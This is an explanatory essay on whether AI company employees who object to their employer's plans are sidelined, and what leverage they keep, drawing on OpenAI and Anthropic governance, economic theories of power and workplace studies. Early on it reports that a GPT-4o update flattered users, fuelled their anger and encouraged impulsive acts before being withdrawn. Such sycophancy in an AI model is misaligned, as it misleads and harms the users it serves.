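# Whether AI company employees who dissent are sidelined, and what leverage they keep

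## Dissent, sidelining and leverage inside an AI company

Employees of AI companies sometimes object to their employer's plans, and the employer is usually free to go ahead anyway. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who spend time with each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the other results and released the update. Within days it was clear that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

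The testers lost the argument, but OpenAI reported no change in their jobs and promised to give hands-on testing more weight in later launches. Testers who keep their role can object again and may get a better hearing. An employee who is replaced as a tester after objecting loses more, because they can no longer raise concerns from that role.

Dissent is an employee's open disagreement with an employer's decision, whether inside the company or in public. Workplace researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up at work to change something, and "exit" to mean leaving or the credible possibility of leaving.

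A company sidelines a critic when it reduces their role, resources, information or contacts because of their dissent but keeps them employed. Sidelining goes further than overruling an employee on one question, because it also weakens any objections they raise later. The two are hard to distinguish when the dispute is about resources. If executives refuse a safety team's request for more computing power, they both overrule the team and leave it weaker. Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because of a complaint or report. It includes dismissal, which sidelining does not, and the law protects against only some of it.

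An employee has leverage when they can change a decision because the decision-maker would lose something by ignoring them. Being right or holding a senior title does not provide it. Much of it depends on access to what the company relies on: computing power, models, code, data, meetings and senior people. It also depends on what the company would lose if the employee left or refused to do the work. That loss varies widely between employees, and managers know it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that the aim is to "understand who the key people we need to keep are", not to retain everybody.

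### How a large AI company decides

Very few people make the final decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for each major release, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model, and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

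The board of directors may reverse the executives' decisions. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee has belonged to the nonprofit that oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, interprets the committee's powers as including a right to halt a release. It also notes that the members are part-time and says it found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise it.

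Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, has a similar structure. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety policy, make the final judgment on its periodic risk reports and on the plans that depend on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires both officers to pass the internal feedback on each report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors. A written objection can therefore reach the board and the trust even if the two officers reject it. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose comparable risks anyway.

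Safety teams, whose job is to find and reduce the risks of an AI company's models, work far below this level. Their members run many of the tests and write many of the reports that the committees read. They are also more likely than most employees to dissent, because the company pays them to find fault with its product.

Control over computing power ("compute") carries a good deal of influence, because researchers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and study models, and there are never enough. Chen told Core Memory that he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months. The research staff numbered about 500 at the time. Staff learn what matters from the ranking and from the compute that follows from it, and some projects get none. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI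 President Greg Brockman* that its "most intense internal conversations" concern this allocation. A researcher's project can drop from 40th to 240th without anyone reprimanding the researcher, who may never learn whether an argument in a meeting had anything to do with it.

Pay gives employees a reason to stay. AI companies pay partly in shares, which employees typically earn over several years, so leaving early means giving some up. A private company's shares are also hard to sell without its consent. According to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*, until 2024 departing OpenAI staff faced agreements under which they could allegedly lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and those shares could be worth far more than their salaries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision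 and promised to change it.

### What can happen after an objection

The company may accept the objection. The most dramatic case at an AI company was over its leadership rather than a model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was back within days. Hardly any other dissenters have had such broad support from their colleagues.

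Presumably, leaders more often hear an objection once and overrule it. In June 2025 OpenAI staff flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence, and about a dozen of them debated whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. The user later became the suspect in an attack that killed eight people and injured 27 at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and Altman apologised to the town. Two outlets summarise the original *Wall Street Journal* report differently. According to The Standard, some employees urged leaders to alert the authorities and the leaders decided against it, which would make this a case of overruled dissent. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff group itself decided not to, which would make it a disagreement among colleagues over a hard case.

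An employee may also raise the same objection for months or years without effect. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" and had finally reached a breaking point. Outsiders can hardly see this while it is happening, because the employee keeps the job and still attends meetings, and the company can truthfully say that it listens.

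Next, the company may reassign the employee, leave them in the same job with fewer resources, or dismiss them. Reassignment can affect a whole team. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the members to other divisions, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). As for resources, OpenAI had promised Leike's team 20% of its compute, but the team never received it, according to Fortune (2024).

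This order runs from mild to severe for the employee, who can fare badly even when the company accepts the objection. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations of three safety researchers it had just dismissed. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. A company can also adopt a critic's proposal and never invite the critic to another meeting. Anyone counting how often dissent "works" has to specify whether they mean the outcome for the employee or for the objection.

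### Telling sidelining from an ordinary reorganisation

AI companies reorganise constantly, and most people whose jobs change have not upset anyone. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to a different role in its research organisation in 2024. Mądry had set up the company's Preparedness team to assess dangerous capabilities in its models. The move alone is consistent with a punishment, a promotion, or a wish to return to research. Six checks help to narrow down the reason for a move like this.

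Whether an employee was sidelined for dissenting depends first on whether they had dissented and whether the decision-maker knew, since a manager cannot punish an objection that never reached them. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its safety commitments anonymously. Anonymity makes retaliation harder, but if a manager guesses who wrote a report, the employee will struggle to show that the manager knew.

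Timing is weaker evidence that someone was sidelined for dissent in this industry than it seems. Where leaders re-rank every project every month or two, almost any cut will fall within weeks of somebody's objection, so a demotion two weeks after a heated meeting may be a coincidence. Timing is stronger evidence when the change comes outside the usual cycle, or when it reverses a decision the same managers made shortly before the dispute.

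The most informative comparison is with colleagues who did similar work but had not dissented. A reorganisation explains little about a dissenter's treatment if those colleagues kept their roles and budgets, and more if everyone in the unit moved. But a company can also dissolve a whole unit because the unit is troublesome, and then the right comparison is with other units of similar size and cost. OpenAI's break-up of its Preparedness team in August 2026 shows the difficulty. The company handed the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The break-up came during a general tightening before a planned stock market listing, in which OpenAI had also closed its video app Sora, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The cuts to commercial products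 count somewhat against the idea that OpenAI was singling out its critics. A firmer conclusion would require knowing whether the team's members had opposed particular launches, and how teams with no such history fared.

An employee's new title may not show how their powers and resources have changed. A former team head may have a grander title but no staff, compute or part in launch reviews, or a lesser title and the same access as before. It is more useful to record who reports to the person, which models and data they can open, which meetings they attend, and whether a release still needs their signature.

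A company's stated reason for a personnel decision is a pretext if it is not the real one. Pretexts tend to be vague, to shift over time, or to fit badly with what the company does next. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Transformer. If that was the real reason, the same work should have continued elsewhere in the company with at least comparable compute, which can be checked.

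The last question is whether the person agreed to the move. Consent counts for a lot if the employee asked for the new job or could have refused it without penalty, and for less if the alternative was to leave and forfeit shares.

These checks usually give mixed results, as they do for the Superalignment team's compute. Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its compute shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for that dismissal, so the chief executive certainly knew of the dissent, and the timing fits. But if the shortage grew worse, it had begun before the vote, and Brockman has described compute as scarce across the company for years. The case looks suspicious but remains unproven, because there is no comparison with how other research teams' requests fared in the same months.

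### Which cases become public

Nearly everything the public knows about dissent at AI companies is distorted by a selection effect, because usually only the dramatic cases become known. Dismissals and angry resignations make news. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, both with public warnings. A researcher who privately talks a manager out of a bad launch has no reason to tell a journalist, and one whom the company has quietly demoted may keep silent for several reasons, including unvested shares and the hope of getting the old job back.

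Public cases can exaggerate how often companies fire critics while hiding most of the people they sideline. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 employees object to something in a year. The company accepts 30 of the objections, overrules 60 without changing those employees' roles, sidelines eight people and dismisses two. The press learns of both dismissals, one of the sidelinings and three of the other 90 cases. A reader who sees only these six cases might conclude that a third of dissenters lose their jobs, when the true figure is 2%, and would miss seven of the eight sidelinings.

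Successes sometimes become public, mostly by accident. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, revealed under questioning in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, found this encouraging and noted that the details remain unknown. Those details include whether any employee's objection led to the delays.

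Hindsight also biases which cases become known. The GPT-4o testers and the staff who worried about the ChatGPT user are known because events went badly afterwards. Other testers have surely felt that a model was slightly off when it was fine, but no company writes a public post-mortem about them. Overruled employees whose cases become public are therefore right more often than overruled employees in general.

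Fear keeps some dissent out of the record. In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking for whistleblower protections. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, one of the organisers said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Others may not have signed at all. When employees stay silent because they have seen what happened to a colleague who spoke up, it is called a chilling effect, and their objections go uncounted.

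Most of the known cases also come from one company, OpenAI. It may treat dissenters worse than its rivals do, or more of its cases may have become public because it is among the most closely watched companies in the industry, many of its former employees are willing to talk, and its directors had to testify in a lawsuit. The number of public cases doesn't show which explanation is right. Nor does a lack of scandals at a rival show that its staff are content, since they may just be keeping quiet.

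## Where an employee's leverage comes from

Too few cases are public to explain why managers give way to one employee and overrule another. Sociologists and economists have studied the general question since at least the 1960s. Their theories mostly concern small groups, states and ordinary firms, so applying them to an AI company takes some guesswork. But they help explain how an employee can lose influence while keeping the same job, skills and opinions.

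### Dependence and exit

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) treats power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person, because the same person may dominate one colleague and defer to another. A depends on B more when A cares more about something B can provide, and less when A can easily get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, so two parties who depend heavily on each other each have a lot of power over the other.

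A researcher has power over an AI company if it needs their work and would struggle to get it from anyone else. The company has power over researchers who want the salary, the shares and the chance to work on the best models, and who couldn't easily find all three elsewhere. A good offer from a rival makes a researcher less dependent on the company, but it doesn't make the company need the researcher more.

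An employee's leverage depends more on how hard they are to replace than on how important their work is. Emerson thought the decisive reason a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder is that good pitchers are harder to find. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who does essential work may still have little leverage if three colleagues could take it over next week.

Emerson also listed four ways a lopsided relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one offers, or find another source for it. It can also give the stronger party a reason to value the relationship more, usually through status, or join with others so that the stronger party can't get what it wants elsewhere. A further response is for the weaker party to change its own values until complying no longer bothers it, which leaves the balance of power as it was.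 An engineer who opposed a product and a year later sees nothing wrong with it may have heard a good argument, or may just have got used to being overruled.

Companies can use status to make their most valuable staff more dependent on them. In Emerson's hypothetical group of five, the group depends on its most valued member at a level of 5, but that member depends on the group at a level of only 1 because other groups would gladly take them. The group gives the member prestige until the member's dependence also reaches 5. A grand title for a prominent critic may be sincere recognition, but it still gives the critic more to lose. In two experiments Emerson reported, people conformed more when they had invested more in a group and less when other groups accepted them, which fits the theory.

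In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain. Being able to leave makes them less willing to go to the trouble of complaining, but it also makes their complaints more effective, because the organisation knows they may go.

In a 2017 formal model by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, a government gives way to a citizen only if losing the citizen would hurt it more than conceding would, and only if the citizen would lose less by leaving than by staying without the concession. When both conditions hold, the citizen doesn't even need to complain. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad. Some employees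 probably have this kind of leverage, but records of dissent wouldn't show it, because managers would drop a plan before anyone objected.

Employees can also have influence without being able to leave. Those who cannot leave have more reason to organise, and leaders can learn something new from complaints.

### How access makes an employee hard to replace

Emerson's theory does not explain how an employee becomes scarce. Rajan and Zingales (1998) addressed this in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* by attributing employees' power to access, meaning the ability to use or work with a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a set of clients. Economists had mostly traced power inside a firm to ownership, since whoever owns a machine can stop others from using it. But employees rarely own anything the firm depends on, and some still have power.

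The firm first lets an employee work with the resource. UNAM's *El poder en la teoría de la firma* explains, in a summary of the theory, that this gives the employee a chance to specialise but no new rights of control. The employee then puts time and effort into learning to use the resource well, which makes it worth more with this employee than with anyone else. The firm still owns the resource and can lock the employee out, but it would then lose the difference in value.

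Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists worked, illustrated this with a stockbroker. A brokerage gives a new broker some leads. At first the broker is worth little to the firm, which can give the leads to someone else. Once he has turned them into clients who trust him, the firm can't reassign them without risking their business. A broker who neglects the leads gains no leverage. Rajan and Zingales considered this an advantage of access over ownership, because an owner has some power whether or not they put in the work.

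A researcher who spends a year working with successive versions of an AI company's unreleased model learns where it tends to fail, which internal tests are misleading and which engineer can fix the training code. The company owns the model and the code, but giving someone else access to them doesn't transfer that knowledge.

The company can, however, stop an employee's knowledge from growing. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) extends the earlier theory with a model in which whoever controls the resource decides at the start of each period who may work with it, and no contract can guarantee access in later periods. OpenAI's regular re-ranking of its research projects works in much the same way. OpenAI also promised computing power to its Superalignment team and did not keep the promise. A contract is little help in such cases, because an enforceable promise would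 have had to specify which chips, when, and who decides whether a request was reasonable, and few employees could negotiate those terms.

An employee's leverage also depends on who would leave with them. Rajan and Zingales imagined a watchmaker with two assistants and a superior technique. Anyone working with the watchmaker produces 1. An assistant who opens a rival shop with an imperfect copy of the technique produces 0.75, and the town has room only for the shop that makes more. If both assistants deal only with the watchmaker, neither can compete, because the watchmaker alone still makes 1.

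Suppose Ram reports to Pietro instead. Ram has learned to work with Pietro and is useless without him, so he follows if Pietro leaves. Together they make 1.5 and put the watchmaker out of business. Pietro keeps 1.125 of that, compared with 0.75 if he had stayed loyal.

An AI company has to consider which employees would follow a team leader who resigns over a decision, even though few dissenters want to steal a technique and start a rival firm. If executives split up the team or have its members report directly to them, the leader keeps the same skills and salary but loses most of the leverage.

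Owners can badly misjudge an employee's leverage. In 1994 American fund managers, who controlled 30% of the shares in the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, opposed a generous package of share options for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several senior executives followed, and their new agency soon took important clients from the old one. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, concluded that the directors should have acted much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients. They also recommended paying staff in shares that they earn only by staying. This was advice on keeping a firm together, but a manager could also use it to weaken a critic.

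Skills that other companies in the industry can use make it easier for an employee to leave. Knowledge of one firm's own systems and people makes an employee harder to replace, but other employers won't pay much for it. An engineer who alone understands an internal training system may therefore be very hard to replace and still have few outside offers, while a well-known researcher may have plenty of offers but several colleagues who could do the same work. Employees with both kinds of skill have the most leverage.

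### When a decision needs willing people

Even with no prospect of leaving, an employee can also influence a decision that will fail unless they work hard on it. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a firm with two people. A decision-maker, who has information about which project is better, chooses one, and an implementer carries it out. Each has a favourite project. In the paper, "dissent" means only that their preferences differ, whether or not anyone speaks up.

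Suppose the decision-maker wants to release a product now, but her information favours waiting. If the implementer also wants an early release, he will work hard on it regardless, so she can ignore the evidence without losing his effort. If he would rather wait, he will put real effort into an early release only if he believes the evidence supports it, so she gives the evidence more weight. Because he knows this, he has reason to think the evidence is good when she does order an early release. Her order is therefore more convincing than it would be if her staff already wanted an early release.

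The drawback is that people work less hard on projects they dislike. An earlier version, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), described this effect as "passive resistance" in the chain of command and found that some disagreement can be useful. A company that staffs a project only with people who believe in it gets more effort but loses a check on its judgment.

Acharya, Myers and Rajan argued that even where shareholders are scattered and powerless, key employees who care about the company's future can restrain a short-sighted chief executive because they could withdraw their contributions.

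The people who carry out a decision have this kind of influence. Engineers who object to a military contract, as some at Google have objected to Pentagon work, may be the ones who would have to build the system. Safety testers usually have less influence. OpenAI could presumably release the GPT-4o update without any more work from the testers who had doubts about it.

### A worked example

These theories suggest a simple calculation for a manager facing a critic. All the numbers below are illustrative, and the unit could be anything.

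Suppose a critic wants the company to delay a product. The company would lose 20 by delaying it and 30 if the critic left. If managers think there is a 50% chance that the critic will leave over a refusal, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is less than 20, so they refuse. At 80%, the expected loss is 24, so they concede. They concede whenever they think the chance of departure is above two-thirds.

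The company may also be able to train a successor, get the critic's work written down and move the critic to another job, at a total cost of 12. A departure would then cost only 5. With an 80% chance of departure, the expected total is 12 + (0.8 × 5) = 16. This is less than 20, so a company with enough warning moves the critic first and then refuses.

| Chance the critic leaves | Refuse | Concede | Hand over the work, then refuse |
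|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 20 | 14.5 |
| 80% | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| 100% | 30 | 20 | 17 |

Once a handover is possible, conceding is never the least damaging choice here, even if the critic is certain to leave. Being moved might make the critic angrier and more likely to resign, but that adds at most 1 to the total of 16. In the 50% row, managers would have refused anyway, yet moving the critic first is still slightly less damaging, so an employee can lose a role over a threat that was never going to work.

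An employee's leverage depends partly on timing, because handing over work takes time. If the company must decide this week and a successor needs three months of training, its choice is between losing 20 and losing 24, and the critic wins. A considerate critic who warns managers months ahead gives them time to train a successor. But plans are also easier to change before anyone has announced a date. If a delay would lose the company only 10 at that stage, it does better to concede than to hand over the work. The worst time to object may be in the middle, when the company has committed to the plan but still has time to find a replacement.

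**Credibility.** The calculation uses the managers' estimate of whether the critic will leave, which can be wrong. Unvested shares, a mortgage or a visa tied to the job lower that estimate, and an offer from a rival raises it. A third threat to resign will carry little weight if the critic stayed after the first two. Once the critic does resign, the threat is gone, because the company has already suffered the loss and conceding won't undo it unless the person might come back. Managers may also consider how conceding would affect other staff. If they expect one concession to encourage five more demands, they may put the harm from conceding well above 20.

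**Replaceability.** At an 80% chance of departure, the critic keeps the stronger bargaining position only if the handover costs more than 16. Good documentation, shared code and a trained deputy all lower that cost. Rajan has argued that entrepreneurs who want outside money have to standardise their firms so that everyone in them, including the founders, can be replaced. AI systems that can do more of the research would lower the cost of a handover further.

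Safety staff could protect their position by keeping their methods to themselves, but a test is a poor safeguard if only one person can run it.

### Influence without the threat to stop work

Employees also influence decisions by telling managers something they didn't know, by arguing well, or by being trusted for their judgment. *The Bases of Social Power* (John French and Bertram Raven, 1959) separated types of power partly by the changes each one produces. Emerson thought his idea of dependence covered most of their list. The distinctions still matter for an employee who may lose access, because some types of power last longer than others.

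The first leverage a critic loses is the ability to withhold work, because refusing to do a job has almost no effect on the company once a successor can do it. Knowledge the critic never managed to write down or teach may stay valuable for a while, mostly until a new system replaces the one they knew.

A researcher who has lost access to a company's models still knows how last year's model behaved, what the tests found and why the team was worried. That knowledge can remain useful to colleagues, directors or regulators, within the limits of confidentiality agreements. But it becomes less and less relevant to current models. Managers can answer each new objection by saying that the problem has been fixed, and the researcher can't check that claim without access.

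A critic's arguments can still influence decisions after the critic loses access to the discussions. If a critic has already persuaded the head of engineering that a test is necessary, the test may continue after the critic has moved to another building. Persuading anyone of something new is harder, because much of that persuasion happens in meetings and shared documents that the critic no longer sees. Removing a critic from a meeting can therefore reduce their influence even if threats would never have worked on anyone there.

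Colleagues' trust in a critic rests partly on recent work, so it fades when the critic no longer has any to show. A reputation among outside researchers, journalists or officials doesn't depend on the employer in the same way, and a public dispute may even make the critic better known. An outside reputation also makes good job offers more likely, which makes a threat to leave more credible.

Public criticism can inform people outside the company, and the threat of it gives employees leverage because it can harm the company without their withholding any work. Losing access may make this threat more believable, since an employee with no projects and no prospects has less to lose. But using this leverage is risky, because the company may see even a hint of the threat as a breach of trust.

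### What the models leave out

In the worked example, the company always loses 20 by conceding. A moral argument can change that number, because a chief executive who becomes convinced that a product would hurt people may no longer see the delay as a loss. The critic then needs no leverage. The calculation can't predict when this will happen, and it applies only after persuasion has failed.

Hirschman used loyalty to explain why some people stay and complain when they could easily leave. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that it was an "ad hoc equation-filler" which could account for almost any outcome. Loyalty can weaken a critic's position if managers know that the person would never leave.

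Friendship matters for similar reasons. A manager may refuse to move an old friend even when the move would bring a net benefit, or may push out a disliked colleague at a net loss. Emerson's definition of dependence is broad enough to include affection and respect, so he could say that the manager depends on the friend. But if any motive counts as dependence, the theory can explain every outcome after the fact but predicts very little.

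Emerson argued that shared ideas of what a boss may fairly demand also limit managers. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but the faculty would side with a professor who was told to polish the dean's car. Colleagues who accept an ordinary reassignment may object to one that looks like a punishment, which would raise the cost of the handover above 12.

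The example also treats the company as a single person who weighs every consequence. In practice, the manager who moves a critic may escape an irritating argument every week, while the critic's absence harms another department a year later. A critic can therefore lose the job even when the company as a whole would be better off keeping them.

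## What usually happens to employees who object: studies from other workplaces

Most managers are probably less deliberate than those in the worked example, who weighed conceding to a critic against losing them. An objection can affect how managers rate an employee, whether they recommend a promotion and whom they trust with a bigger job, even if they never consider what they would lose if the employee left. Researchers have looked for such effects in restaurants, offices, laboratories and court records. Most of this research concerns either employees who disagree about how to do their jobs or employees who report wrongdoing. Those who report wrongdoing seem to fare much worse, so statistics about them are a poor guide to ordinary disagreement.

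### How managers judge employees who disagree

*What do proactive people do?* (2001), a two-year study by Seibert, Kraimer and Crant of 180 full-time employees and their supervisors, found that speaking up more often was associated with slower career progress, measured by pay rises and promotions. The researchers had considered speaking up as one of four possible reasons why people who habitually take the initiative tend to do well at work. The other three, innovating, understanding office politics and actively managing one's career, were all associated with faster progress.

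This doesn't show that speaking up held anyone back. The researchers measured speaking up at the end of the two years but counted pay rises and promotions from throughout that period. An employee who missed a promotion in the first year may have had more to complain about in the second. The researchers also analysed the four kinds of behaviour together, so in effect they compared outspoken employees with quieter colleagues who were just as innovative. Someone whose objections led to useful new ideas could still have gained more in pay and promotions overall.

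Ethan Burris (2012) used experiments to get closer to cause and effect. He distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. He began with a field study of 281 restaurants, according to a summary by the Institute for PR. Restaurant managers described how they spoke to their district managers, who rated their performance. Managers who challenged more got worse ratings, and more supportive managers got better ones.

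Poor performers might also have had more to object to, so Burris asked 45 business students and working professionals to act as managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger's performance lower, saw the challenger as less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In another experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookshop chain's new music department. Members who spoke up in more challenging ways again tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

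Both experiments were small, and nobody's job depended on them. But they suggest that a challenge can hurt both the objection and the employee who raises it, partly because the employee comes across as disloyal or threatening.

In two studies published in 2025, Troy Smith, Bradley Kirkman and colleagues measured how much power leaders are willing to give an employee, which is closer to sidelining than a poor rating is. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* describes both studies. One surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and employees in China, across several industries, three times over six weeks. In the other, 528 American adults imagined being a corporate leader and read one of several descriptions of an employee. In both studies, leaders gave less power to employees who challenged decisions, because they saw these employees as a threat, and more to employees who supported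 the status quo, because they assumed these employees shared their goals.

The one exception was that leaders didn't feel threatened by challengers who also helped them a great deal, for instance by taking on part of a heavy workload. Critics who refuse to do the work in order to gain leverage may become harder to ignore, but they also stop giving the help that made their earlier objections seem harmless.

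### Evidence that speaking up pays

Most research on performance ratings, however, finds that managers generally give better ratings to employees who speak up more. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviewed 163 articles containing 238 studies of what happens after employees speak up with constructive intent inside their organisation, and found this pattern across a range of settings and research designs. Job candidates who mentioned times they had spoken up also got better evaluations and higher salary recommendations.

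Speaking up can also raise an employee's standing. *Speaking up and moving up* (Weiss and Morrison, 2019) found that people gave higher status to employees who spoke up than to those who kept quiet. People also saw those who spoke up as more capable of getting things done and more concerned for others. Employees who speak up are also less inclined to leave, though perhaps only because people who plan to leave don't bother to complain.

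There is less evidence on careers than on ratings. Only four of the studies in the review used objective records or third parties to assess the performance of people who spoke up, and their results were mixed. One study found no relationship between speaking up and career growth. A good rating should help with promotion, but few researchers have followed the same employees long enough to see whether it does.

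### Why the results conflict

What happens to employees who speak up depends largely on what they say. Researchers call suggestions for doing things better "promotive" voice and warnings about harmful practices "prohibitive" voice. *A Meta‐Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies and found that employees who made more suggestions tended to have better job performance, while those who gave more warnings tended to have worse.

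When the meta-analysis combined the two, speaking up had a moderate association with job performance. The association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped beyond them. Good workers may therefore speak up more but earn their good ratings mainly through their other work. If so, speaking up more probably wouldn't raise an employee's rating by itself.

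Most surveys have also asked mainly about suggestions, even when the researchers wrote about voice in general. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, researchers usually relied on two questionnaires, with items such as whether an employee speaks up with ideas for new projects or changes in procedures. A manager can easily like an employee who does that, so the generally favourable results are weaker evidence about what happens to an employee who objects to the manager's favourite project.

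Results also depend on whether researchers ask the employee or the manager how much the employee speaks up. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, asked both. They studied 7,578 employees and 335 general managers at a national restaurant chain, and looked at performance ratings and whether the employer made employees leave. Employees did well on these measures when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. They also did well when they rated their own speaking up lower than their managers rated it, and badly when they rated it higher.

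This could mean that speaking up helps only when the manager notices and remembers it. It could also reflect bias in what managers remember. Managers tend to remember constructive contributions from employees they already like, and may remember complaints from those they dislike. Their opinion of an employee would then affect both the performance rating and their estimate of how often the employee spoke up, so the two would rise together even if speaking up had no effect.

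The experiments have a different weakness. In a typical one, a manager proposes a plan, and an employee criticises it and suggests another. The employee is both questioning the plan and contradicting the manager, so nobody can tell which causes offence. Few researchers have compared reactions to a comment such as "we should look at the customer data first" with reactions to the same comment preceded by "I disagree with your proposal".

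Managers tend to feel more threatened when an employee objects in public rather than in private, and they like employees less who go over their heads. They are more willing to back an idea if the employee phrases it as a question, or if it addresses an important problem and takes little effort to carry out. Stating the problem explicitly also helps, because the manager then understands what the employee wants. Managers found messages that combined a concern with a proposed solution harder to process than a concern or a suggestion alone, and were less likely to act on them.

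A warning can seem more urgent than a suggestion, so a manager who dislikes hearing it may still act on it while giving the employee a worse rating.

Giving warnings can also wear employees down, so a critic may go quiet even if no manager has retaliated. In two longitudinal studies by Lin and Johnson, which Nieberle and Fladerer discuss, employees who gave more warnings became more mentally drained, and drained employees spoke up less afterwards. Those who made suggestions became less drained. But even when managers liked an idea, some employees regretted mentioning it because they were told to carry it out and ended up overloaded.

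### How colleagues react

A dissenter also has to keep working with colleagues. In 1951 the social psychologist Stanley Schachter had groups discuss what to do with Johnny Rocco, a fictional juvenile delinquent. Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* describes how one of Schachter's accomplices agreed with the others that Rocco deserved leniency, while another insisted on harsh discipline. The real participants argued with the lone dissenter at first, but eventually ignored him and afterwards said they disliked him.

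Schachter also measured rejection by a vote and by the committee work members assigned to one another. Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. According to FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, a record of attempts to replicate psychological research, participants again rejected the dissenter in the vote, though the effect was smaller. The pattern of conversation tended in the same direction as in 1951, but the replication did not find that groups gave the dissenter lesser committee work.

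The committee result was the experiment's closest thing to sidelining. The two studies are decent evidence that groups come to dislike a lone dissenter, but much weaker evidence that they give the dissenter worse jobs. Both studied strangers in a single discussion, with no boss, no pay and no past favours to return. A group may also be more tolerant of a member it has asked to argue the other side.

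Studies have also found hostility from colleagues, though not towards everyone who speaks up. In three studies by Chen and Treviño, colleagues felt tense or worried when someone objected to a practice on ethical grounds, and they openly backed only people who proposed an ethical improvement. Colleagues were also more likely to ostracise someone whose ideas they considered poor. When a manager adopted an employee's suggestion, colleagues sometimes envied or gossiped about that employee.

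People who spoke up gained status when a colleague publicly endorsed their point, whether it was a suggestion or a warning. The colleague gained status too. Schachter's dissenter had nobody to endorse what he said.

### People who report wrongdoing

Discussions of whistleblowing often cite a figure of 82% from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009). The researchers collected 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had exposed it. Employees had done so in 17% of cases, more often than auditors, financial market regulators or shareholders. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities significantly altered as a result.

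*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) points out that the 82% figure is based on only 17 employees, so it represents 14 people. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 94%.

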